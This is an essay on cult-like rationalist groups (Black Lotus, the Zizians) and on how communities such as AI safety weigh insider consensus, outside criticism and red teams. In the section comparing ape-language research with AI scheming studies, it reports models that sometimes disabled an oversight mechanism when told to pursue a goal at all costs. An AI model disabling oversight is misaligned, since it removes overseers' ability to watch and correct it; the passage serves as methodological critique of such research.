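Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a roleplaying game about people who can reshape reality, to help them ignore social conventions and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of control over the other members.

Dill taught that people constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men mostly act to get sex and women to get resources for their children. If an outsider was popular or respected, he would point out or invent ways that person exploited others. One of Brennan's interviewees considered this teaching the worst harm Black Lotus did, worse than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs. Dill didn't need to forbid members from talking to outsiders if he could convince them that every outsider was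 selfish.

Dill also persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of their time, money or emotional energy would be worth spending on his recovery.

When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask a few other followers to talk to the objector about it. If he asked four people and three told him he was in the wrong, he sent only the fourth. If each person has a 25% chance of taking his side, the chance that at least one of four will is 68%, and with eight people it is 90%. The objector hears from one apparently independent person who agrees with Dill, and never learns about the others. A member who objects should ask other members directly, without letting the leader choose whom they talk to.

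Some members also gained a lot from the camp. One had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building it. He worked sixteen-hour days running a team of about a dozen people and discovered he was good at it. Another still cherishes his experiences there when Dill was away.

CFAR had heard complaints about Dill before they became public. In 2018, its volunteer council for disputes among workshop alumni looked into them and concluded that CFAR didn't need to exclude him. That September, former partners published detailed accusations. The accusations, which include rape, have not been proven. CFAR then banned him, acknowledged that it had handled the matter badly, and disbanded the council. Other rationalist groups excluded him too.

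The council's mistake probably did more damage than declining the case would have. An accused person can cite a favourable finding against the next person who complains, and friends may set aside their doubts. A volunteer panel that lacks the skill to investigate abuse should refer the case to someone who has it, and should never describe a lack of proof as a finding of innocence.

### The Zizians

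Ziz LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work with rationalists and effective altruists. From 2017 she and some friends tried living on boats to escape the high rents. Authorities call her the leader of the "Zizians", but her lawyers say she rejects that name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

The split with the rationalist community took several years. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns. LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and misusing donations. VTDigger reports that police arrested LaSota, Emma Borhanian, Leatham and another friend in November 2019 at a protest against a rationalist event in Sonoma County.

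The Zizians believed that the two halves of the brain can have different values and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. People who tried to sleep this way probably got too little sleep and reasoned worse as a result. The group also drew on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Some rationalists think people should choose the policy that works best when others can predict it, instead of considering each act separately. For example, threatening someone is pointless if everyone knows they never give in. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that they should always escalate when threatened.

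The argument depends on how well a fierce reputation deters people. Suppose someone faces ten threats a year. They lose 10 points each time they give in, and 100 each time they refuse and the other side carries out the threat. If they always give in, they lose 100 points a year. If a reputation for refusing prevents all ten threats, they lose nothing. But if it prevents only eight, they lose 200 on the other two, so refusing is better only if it deters more than nine threats in ten. A landlord suing for unpaid rent or an officer stopping a car is unlikely to be deterred, because both have legal backing. Attacking them would also be much worse than refusing, since it harms someone else and brings in the police.

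### The deaths and the prosecutions

By 2022 several Zizians were living in converted trucks on Curtis Lind's lot in Vallejo, California. Lind sued them for back rent. According to Courthouse News, they were facing eviction that November, when prosecutors say tenants attacked him.

| Date and place | Who died | What the authorities allege | State of the case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian | She, Suri Dao and Leatham attacked Lind, who shot her in self-defence | Dao and Leatham face charges of murder and attempted murder, with a trial due in January 2027 |
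| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, took part in shooting them | Prosecutors charged her with murder in June 2026, and she denies it |
| January 17, 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder lay in wait and stabbed him, to stop him testifying about the 2022 attack | Snyder faces a murder charge, and no verdict is known |
| January 20, 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut fired at Maland during a traffic stop, and a shootout followed | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

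Two of the six people who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group. Lind shot Borhanian, but prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with her murder on the theory that their attack caused her death. No court is known to have convicted anyone over any of the six deaths. Some accounts still state allegations as fact. Courthouse News wrote in 2025 that Snyder had killed Lind, while noting in the same sentence that he was awaiting trial.

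The cases have moved slowly. The Independent describes years of disputes in the Dao and Leatham case over vegan diets, mental competence and the defendants' identities, since Dao once gave the name "Joshua of Nazareth". Court documents also contain allegations that guards abused the defendants and that jails denied them hormone medication.

In the Vermont case, Youngblut's lawyer questioned the accuracy of law enforcement's account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). By July 2026, the defence had waited 18 months for much of the evidence and feared that some of it might disappear from officers' personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). That September, at the first hearing in over a year, the judge told the lawyers that she would now supervise the exchange of evidence, and scheduled another hearing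 for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

Michelle Zajko is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland. She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. The prosecutor says at least two people entered the house, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Hours earlier, Rita Zajko had texted her daughter to try to end their estrangement, but got no reply.

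LaSota faces charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. None of these charges concerns a killing. A judge in the federal case ordered an evaluation of her mental competence, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself.

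### Why some groups stayed healthy

Brennan starts with Yudkowsky's essays, which seem to promise that anyone can learn to think better, solve their own problems and help save the world. That promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to afford a place to sleep. Trans people were especially common, often because their families had cut them off.

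But healthy groups took in similar people too. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He believed the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. The people around him helped him learn skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

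When Brennan asked about daily life, people from demanding but healthy groups such as Benton House talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games. People from the troubled groups remembered endless conversations about psychology and each other. One described tense ten-hour discussions about whether eating the last chip meant someone intended to let down their comrades. CFAR also worked on psychology, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

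Brennan concludes that groups do better when they have to accomplish something in the outside world. It is easier to check whether a program works than whether a theory about a housemate's hidden motives is true. A group that believes humanity's survival is at stake can treat even a quarrel about the dishes as enormously important. People who can't find a job in AI safety may be particularly tempted to work on fixing their own minds instead, so that they can be useful later.

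The comparison is the most valuable part of the study because Benton House helped people despite its high stakes and vulnerable members. But causation could also run the other way, since housemates who are already fighting will spend more time talking about their feelings and less time programming. Black Lotus also had a very practical task, putting up a working camp in a desert, and this didn't protect its members from Dill.

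### Beliefs or coercion

Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs for the harm, whereas many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as excuses for harm caused by isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. The interviewees disagreed about particular groups, though. One thought Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill, while another blamed his cynical ideology most. People who knew Leverage said it had no single wrongdoer.

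The best evidence that beliefs mattered is Snyder's case, since he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, she can't have influenced him by controlling his sleep or friendships. But this is only one case, and the charge against him is unproved. The Zizians also have no known former members who could describe life inside the group, so Brennan calls any account of it speculative. Rationalists take ideas unusually seriously, so they may be too ready to explain behaviour by ideas.

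Both explanations probably apply. People at Leverage held the long sessions because of a theory about minds, and their isolation meant there was nobody nearby to object to the theory or the sessions. The theory affected what kind of harm they did, and their dependence on Leverage for work, housing and companionship made the harm harder to stop.

Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists have more such groups than other people. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. Suppose one small group in 50 goes badly wrong in any subculture. About six failures would then be normal in a community with 300 small groups but alarming in one with 60, and nobody has counted how many small groups rationalists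 have.

Some of Brennan's advice makes sense whichever explanation is right. Brennan tells people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. Before accepting something because everyone around them believes it, they should check the argument or ask somebody they didn't meet through the group. They should also be careful about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go.

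Brennan also warns against long, abstract arguments, especially those used to justify hurting someone. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only about a 35% chance of being right at every step. Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about things, such as murder, that nobody should do even for an apparently good reason. This would help protect them from both bad reasoning and persuasive leaders.

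### Shunning

While Leverage was running, many other rationalists disapproved of it. Members had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people outside. In the invented example of the strict group, committed members would put up with worse treatment once their outside friends had gone. A community that shuns a group's members can have the same effect, even if the group's leader does nothing to isolate them.

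CFAR had good reason to stop inviting LaSota, and others had good reason to exclude Dill. Organisers have to protect the people who attend their events, and a warning may stop someone from moving into a dangerous house. There is no good evidence that exclusion made the Zizians violent. LaSota's group had its own grievances against CFAR and MIRI, and members often cut off their old friends themselves. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months.

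Brennan recommends staying in touch with people whose group is becoming dysfunctional, without attacking the group or making them defend it. Organisers can still bar a dangerous leader from events, warn newcomers about the group, and welcome ordinary members who haven't hurt anyone. Friends can keep inviting those members to dinner and talk about something other than the group.

If members of a group have threatened or attacked people, friends shouldn't visit the group's house or try to reform anyone alone. They should tell the police and whoever is in danger, and keep a phone number or email address that a frightened member can use. Friends can offer someone who leaves what they may need, such as a bed for a few weeks and help finding work, without first demanding that they denounce the people they lived with.

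## Deciding how far to trust the group's own consensus

Checking a belief with outsiders is harder when the group includes many of the people who have studied the question. For example, the people who have thought longest about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe often know one another and often agree. Their agreement is some evidence, but its strength depends on how they reached it.

### How insular the field is

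The most detailed figures come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They studied how often AI safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, a field that deals with present harms such as biased hiring software. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held since 2020, then narrowed them to 6,442 by searching for terms typical of either field and using a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

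Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. They report that this is more than chance would produce, but they don't give the figure expected by chance. The sizes of the camps allow a rough estimate of it. Among the repeat authors, 1,233 had used only safety terms and 1,003 only ethics terms. The last column shows what would happen if people in camps of those sizes paired up at random.

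| Collaborations counted | Within the same camp | With random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Those involving a safety researcher | 73.5% | about 38% |
| Those involving an ethics researcher | 68.2% | about 29% |

The figures for each camp are lower than the total because a collaboration across the divide counts against both camps but only once in the total. About 169 in every 1,000 collaborations cross the divide, compared with about 495 if pairing were random.

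The real divide is probably narrower than that. Among repeat authors, 51% had used terms from both fields, and the three percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves these people out or assigns each to one camp. The labels also exaggerate the separation because they are based on the papers each person has written, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. The tests against chance don't correct for this.

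Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when they randomly shuffled the authors' field labels, so most of this concentration comes from the usual structure of co-authorship networks.

Some separation is harmless, since people who study different things have less reason to write together. Separation matters more if a field never uses the methods that could prove it wrong. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), 97.1% of 2,182 safety papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, and only about 1% studied people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that those with a technical focus collaborated least across disciplines.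 Its participants were recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the survey probably missed the most insular researchers.

Counts of conference papers leave out research that people post only on forums. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues' ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argues that the community uses these both to recruit people and to produce its claims about AI. In their hypothetical example, a student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and uses the community's forums to learn how to make them safer. Each step is reasonable, but the student's worries, reading and career plan have all come from one community.

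In the Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that research posted on the forums isn't peer reviewed, and that people quickly build on one another's posts because the subject feels urgent. An early mistake can therefore become an assumption in later work before any outsider has seen it.

Critics of the community, such as Ahmed, have a similar problem. The ethnography appeared in a special journal issue about power in AI, which collected papers that had struggled to find a publisher elsewhere. One of its editors explained in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed each other's work. Reviewers who share an author's view of the AI industry may miss what the author missed.

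Outside checks on alignment research also seem to be rare. Navaie, who proposed the disclosure ladder for hazardous research, examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red team's study of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the share of all alignment papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

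Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is in progress. The test is also harsh, because a paper announcing a new result can rarely cite an independent replication of it. Counting the replications that appear over the next two years would be fairer. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations properly, but authors can only discuss the limitations they have noticed.

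### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Researchers who share a hope or a fear can mislead each other for years. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want it to have.

The ape language research began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". That looked like a new phrase for a new thing, though she may just have signed for the water and then for the bird. But researchers were devoted to their animals, collected the most impressive anecdotes, and didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance.

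Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared the excitement. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and hoped Nim would one day interpret for apes in the wild. He recorded Nim's sessions with the trainers. But after watching the tapes for many hours, he saw that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was mostly "give", "orange", "eat" and "me" in varying order. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

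Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. They might have been pursuing an aim of their own or just obeying an emphatic instruction, and researchers need comparison conditions to tell which. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the critics add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of these papers. These authors belong to a close community that expects extremely powerful AI soon, and people who fear rogue AI may be too quick to see signs of it.

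The critics work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the danger seriously. They were judging the methods of papers published by mid-2025, so their criticism doesn't settle what newer models do. The comparison with chimpanzees is also weaker in one respect, because chimpanzees' abilities change little between generations, while AI models improve within months. A claim about AI that rests on poor evidence one year may therefore be true the next.

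Terrace was an insider too. An outsider could hardly have watched all of Nim's lessons or persuaded the trainers to record them. He found the mistake because he kept records of the dull and unsuccessful sessions as well as the impressive ones, and because he looked for a simpler explanation of what Nim was doing. A researcher studying scheming in AI models can do the same by publishing every run of an experiment and saying beforehand which result would count as evidence against scheming.

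### What insularity is good for

A close community can work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which produced one of the scheming papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Conference review also has serious faults, and some overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT. For close to a decade, few people outside the community took its subject seriously enough to review its work.

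Researchers who know and trust each other can also share unfinished or dangerous results without first drawing up a contract. They can skip the basic arguments about whether AI might be dangerous and discuss the details, but if they always do this, they may not notice when one of those arguments no longer holds.

The community has also been right early. In *Ingroup Deference*, the economist Philip Trammell writes that the consensus in effective altruism was arguably ahead of others on COVID and, more recently, on AI progress. He used to think that people in EA should defer to one another no more than to anyone else, but these successes made him reconsider.

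A few good calls can seem more impressive than they are, because people forget the false alarms. Imagine a group that gives each of 25 unrelated disasters a 10% chance of happening this decade, while everyone else gives each a 1% chance. If exactly one happens, it is ten-to-one evidence for the group's forecasts. But each of the 24 that don't happen is slight evidence for everyone else's forecasts, by 99 to 90, and together they cancel the group's advantage almost exactly. A fair test of EA's record would need a full list of its unusual judgements, including its leaders' confidence in Sam Bankman-Fried.

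### Why fifty people can be worth two

When many people estimate the same thing separately, their average is usually more accurate than a typical single estimate, because high and low guesses tend to cancel out. This works only if people don't all make the same mistakes, and the same is true of a vote on whether to publish a dangerous method.

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n equally good judges all have the same correlation with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

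n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

To see why, suppose each person's error has two parts, one shared by everybody and one that is theirs alone, each with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. One person's total error then has a variance of 2, and ρ is 0.5 because half of that variance is shared. Averaging 50 people's estimates cuts the variance of the personal part to 1/50 but leaves the shared part at 1, for a total of 1.02. Dividing 2 by 1.02 gives 1.96, so the average of the 50 estimates is about as accurate as the average of two estimates with independent errors.

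| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 50 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors makes a group of 50 only as informative as about eight independent people. Adding members soon stops helping, because a group of any size is never more informative than 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is that correlation. At ρ = 0.5, a 51st member adds almost nothing. One equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would raise the equivalent number of independent people from about two to about three, provided that whoever combines the estimates gives the outsider more weight than each member.

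The formula concerns shared mistakes, but people can also agree because they are right. Nearly all doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, because the evidence is overwhelming. But a newcomer can't tell from the agreement alone whether it comes from evidence or from a common teacher. Nobody knows how correlated AI safety researchers' mistakes are, because estimating this would take many questions whose answers have since become known. Hiring through acquaintances and relying on the same few funders probably increase the correlation.

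A group's consensus is weaker evidence when members form their views by watching what respected people think. An anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours' *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?* noticed that when one highly respected member changes their mind, many others soon do too. The page also includes a complaint that people can feel punished for not holding the community's typical views. One contributor wanted to hear from ten people who had each formed a strong opinion independently, rather than from ten who kept adjusting to one another.

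### What a lasting disagreement reveals

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them perfectly when they get new evidence. If each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event.

For example, Jack and Jill both think there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Jack then reads the forecast. Jill knows he has read it, but not what it said, so for now their opinions can differ. When Jack says he puts the chance at 80%, Jill moves to 80% as well, because she knows she would have reached the same number if she had read the forecast. If Jill had evidence of her own, they might have to exchange numbers several times, but they would still end up agreeing.

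People often keep disagreeing after they have heard each other's views. Aumann's theorem implies that they started from different assumptions, or that one of them is reasoning badly or at least suspects the other of it. A difference in what they know can't explain the disagreement by itself.

Trammell uses this to challenge the common practice of ignoring outsiders because they haven't studied the arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky has thought about the danger from AI for decades, and his alarm is evidence that the danger is real. Mark Zuckerberg has studied it much less, but he could adopt Yudkowsky's opinion, and the fact that he doesn't is evidence against it. Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism better than almost anyone, but most outsiders don't take that as a reason to convert.

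This makes *epistemic modesty* attractive. It means giving other people's judgement the same weight as one's own, on the grounds that everybody thinks their own assumptions are the sensible ones. But it is very hard to apply consistently. Someone has to decide whose opinions count, and whether to include people who have never thought about the question. Siding with the majority is also a choice that the minority would reject. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* complained that he had never seen a principled account of when a modest person may act against the judgement of most of the world's eight billion people.

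### Trammell's rule

Trammell shows that people can sometimes avoid that problem, though not solve it, if they know how an opinion came about. In his example, half the population are sceptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and the other half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person then does some research, which has a 1 in 10 chance of justifying a rise of 1/6 in the probability, the same chance of justifying a fall of 1/6, and an 8 in 10 chance of turning up nothing useful. Afterwards the researcher announces a probability of 1/2.

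The researcher could have reached a probability of 1/2 as a sceptic who started at 1/3 and found evidence that added 1/6, or as an enthusiast who started at 1/2 and found nothing. Finding nothing is eight times as likely as finding supporting evidence, so an onlooker who doesn't know the researcher's history gives the first explanation only a 1 in 9 chance. The onlooker therefore raises their own probability by 1/9 of 1/6, which is 1/54. Someone who knows the researcher's history can tell which explanation is right and adjust their own probability accordingly.

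| What the onlooker knows | A sceptic moves to | An enthusiast moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the researcher now says 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| The researcher was a sceptic who found evidence | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The researcher was an enthusiast who found nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The informed observer in the middle row may not know whether sceptics or enthusiasts had the better starting point, but it doesn't matter much because both lead to at least 1/2. That observer can confidently say 1/2 without being immodest, even while half the population stays at 35%. In the last row, the researcher's announcement should change nobody's mind, and uninformed people will give it slightly too much weight.

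Trammell's rule follows from this. People who know a community well should defer to its unusual view if its members started with ordinary opinions and changed their minds because of evidence. If members held that view from the start, those people should move back towards what everyone else thinks.

He applies this tentatively himself. He gives EA members' opinions much more weight than other people's on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks many members, himself included, formed their views through research. He gives their opinions only slightly more weight on extinction from AI, because many early members were worried before there was much research, and people who found the worry absurd tended to leave. He gives their opinions less weight than other people's on polyamory, which is unusually common in EA, because he thinks the community attracts people who are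 open to it and hasn't studied the question especially well.

The departures matter because a group's average can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 50 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another 50 put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. If 40 of the less worried members lose interest and leave, the average rises to about 27%, and an outsider might think the group had learned something. To apply Trammell's rule, one has to find out what particular people used to believe, preferably from what they wrote at the time. Insiders' memories aren't good enough, because most people like to think that evidence persuaded them.

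Trammell also wonders why, if EA knows something important about economic growth, investors haven't read its reports and profited from them. Perhaps the idea looked too unlikely to be worth their time, or it wouldn't have changed how they invest. If no such explanation is plausible, he thinks better information probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

A commenter objected that a view can be unusual from the start and still be right. People in EA have always been open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and a good deal of what sounded like science fiction has lately come true. Trammell replied that outsiders can see that record too, so an insider needs some further reason to give it more weight than they do. The reply is fair, but it assumes outsiders have looked at the record. Many decided years ago that the subject was silly and haven't checked since, and an insider may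 have good reason to know this.

### When to defer more, and when less

Most people trust their own judgement too much, which is a good reason to defer more. Someone who has spent a weekend on a question that able people have studied for years should suspect they have missed something, especially if their objection is obvious. Beginners also have to take most of a subject on trust before they can question any of it. A grantmaker deciding where to send $30 million needs the most accurate opinion available, whoever came up with it.

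Deferring works less well on questions where nobody has much expertise. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans is a better judge of the next one, but years of study don't give a researcher the same kind of authority on how much an animal's suffering matters or what the world will be like in 2060. People also tend to overestimate how much thought has gone into an accepted view. Everyone may assume that some careful group has settled the question when each member of that group was relying on somebody else. A person who always defers also never learns how good their own judgement is.

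A community can also benefit if some members pursue ideas that most people think are wrong. Suppose the favourite approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, and ten less popular ones each have a 10% chance. If ten researchers all choose the favourite, the chance of success is 20%. If each takes a different unpopular approach and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 65%. The researchers can work on these approaches while still agreeing that the favourite is the most likely to succeed.

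Employees sometimes carry out a manager's plan while thinking that another would be better, and large projects depend on their willingness to do so. An organisation that needs everybody to follow one plan should openly ask them to follow it. If it instead presses staff to believe in the plan, they may stop reporting signs that the plan is failing.

People who combine their own view with the experts' can also get the arithmetic wrong. In an example from the commenter who objected to Trammell's rule, an inventor thinks a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. The inventor trusts both views equally, averages the chances to get 50% and the payoffs to get $550, and concludes that the plan is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if the inventor is right and $10 if the experts are, which averages $455. The 50% is correct, but the $550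 is too low. If the plan succeeds, the inventor was probably right about the payoff too, so the expected payoff given success is $910, and half of that is $455. The commenter therefore goes too far in concluding that people should rarely base decisions on blended probabilities.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear from outsiders, often for innocent reasons such as having friends with the same interests. In an *echo chamber*, members may often hear from outsiders but have learned not to trust them.

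Someone in a bubble may change their mind on hearing a good argument from outside. In an echo chamber, the same argument can strengthen the group's hold, because leaders have already warned members that ignorant or hostile people will make it. Members lack trust in outsiders, and that is what they need. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading American white nationalist family. A Jewish fellow student invited Black to regular Shabbat dinners, and over time Black abandoned the movement.

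Much of AI safety's insularity seems to have developed out of convenience, but there is distrust too. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that people in AI safety are probably somewhat prejudiced against work from traditional academia. A contributor to the 80,000 Hours page said that many people in effective altruism think less of anyone who isn't convinced by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. The distrust is mutual. According to Transformer, David Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to think its users are ignorant and very sure of themselves.

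A group can ignore some critics without becoming an echo chamber, since nobody has time to read them all. One reader of *Ingroup Deference* had concluded that echo chambers did less damage than paying attention to crude attacks, which had made the reader less generous and less willing to cooperate. That is a reasonable reaction to a hostile social media feed, but it becomes dangerous when members assume that all critics are as careless as the worst ones. A member can test for this by trying to name two outsiders who disagree with the group and whom other members respect. If there aren't any, the member should find out whether people have read the critics and found their arguments weak, or have only heard that they aren't worth reading.

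### Reporting one's own impression

People in EA often distinguish an *independent impression* from an *all-things-considered view*. The first is what someone would believe from the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves. The second also accounts for what other people think. A researcher might say, "From my own reading, I'd put the risk at 5%. Several people I respect are much more worried, so I'd bet at 15%."

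Separating people's own impressions from the beliefs they hold after trusting others stops a group from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose everyone starts by giving a claim odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%. Ann finds evidence that triples the odds to 3 to 6, or 33%. Ben and Chris have no evidence, but they trust Ann and also say 33%. A newcomer who mistakes these for three independent findings will triple the odds three times and arrive at 82%. If Ben and Chris had said that their own impression was still 14%, the newcomer would have stopped at 33%.

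Separate impressions can also show that a group should be more confident than any of its members. Suppose Dana and Ann both start with odds of 1 to 6 on a claim. Dana finds evidence that multiplies her odds by 12, which takes her to 67%. Ann finds evidence that triples hers, which takes her to 33%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If Dana split the difference with Ann instead, she would drop to 50%, even though Ann's evidence also supports the claim. Dana can work out the combined odds only if Ann shares her starting odds and her evidence.

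The practice may also bring hidden disagreement into the open. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about the future of AI and the field's mistakes, asking them to answer as far as possible from their own understanding, without deferring to others. It found more dissent from the standard views than expected. No comparison group answered without that instruction, so it isn't certain that the instruction made the difference.

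Nobody can perfectly separate their own view from the group's. Someone who has spent five years among people who expect disaster can't work out what they would have thought otherwise. Recording an opinion before hearing anyone else's is much easier. A research team can have everyone write down a number and a reason before a discussion, then read out the answers with the most senior person going last. Anyone relying mostly on a particular report or colleague should name that source, so that ten people who read the same report aren't counted as ten independent sources.

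## Getting criticism that can change decisions

Writing down opinions before a discussion brings out only the doubts people already have. If everyone on a team likes a plan, the team has to get criticism from outside, and someone then has to act on it.

### Where red teams come from

Armies have long played war games in which some officers play the enemy side. American planners in the Cold War called that side "red", after the Soviet Union, which is how red teams got their name. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. The CIA created a "Red Cell" with a similar job just after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

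Criticism can fail to change a decision when the people who own a plan also control how it is tested. In 2002 the American armed forces ran a $250 million war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side and exposed a serious weakness by sinking 16 American ships with a surprise missile attack. The organisers refloated the ships, which was reasonable because thousands of troops still had exercises to complete. But they also restricted what his forces could do from then on, so he gave up his command.

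In 1976 the CIA gave outside experts its secret evidence about Soviet forces and asked them to challenge its estimates. This "Team B" was independent and had excellent access, but its best-known panel consisted of people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. The panel forecast about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the real number. A red team's analysis can be worse than the one it challenges, so decision-makers still have to weigh its arguments.

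A useful red team must be independent of whoever wrote the plan, because a critic who wants a promotion from that person will go easy on the plan. It needs access to the real evidence, or it will spend its time on objections that insiders have already answered. It has to report before the decision, while the plan is still easy to change. Someone with authority also has to respond to its criticisms, since otherwise the easiest response is to thank the critics and change nothing.

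### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Groups often ask a member to play devil's advocate. Experiments suggest that this helps less than including someone who really disagrees.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who people knew believed the assigned position, one who they knew didn't, and one whose beliefs they didn't know. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three, even the advocate who believed the position but was playing a role. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

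Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found in 2002 that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce people's tendency to look for information that supports what they already prefer. They divided 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

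A dissenter can improve a group's decision without being right. Suppose three colleagues all know the same two strengths of candidate B, and each also knows a different strength of candidate A. All three at first prefer B, and they can learn that A is better only by pooling what they know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), gave 135 three-person groups a harder version of this problem, with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when nobody initially favoured the best candidate, and better still when somebody did.

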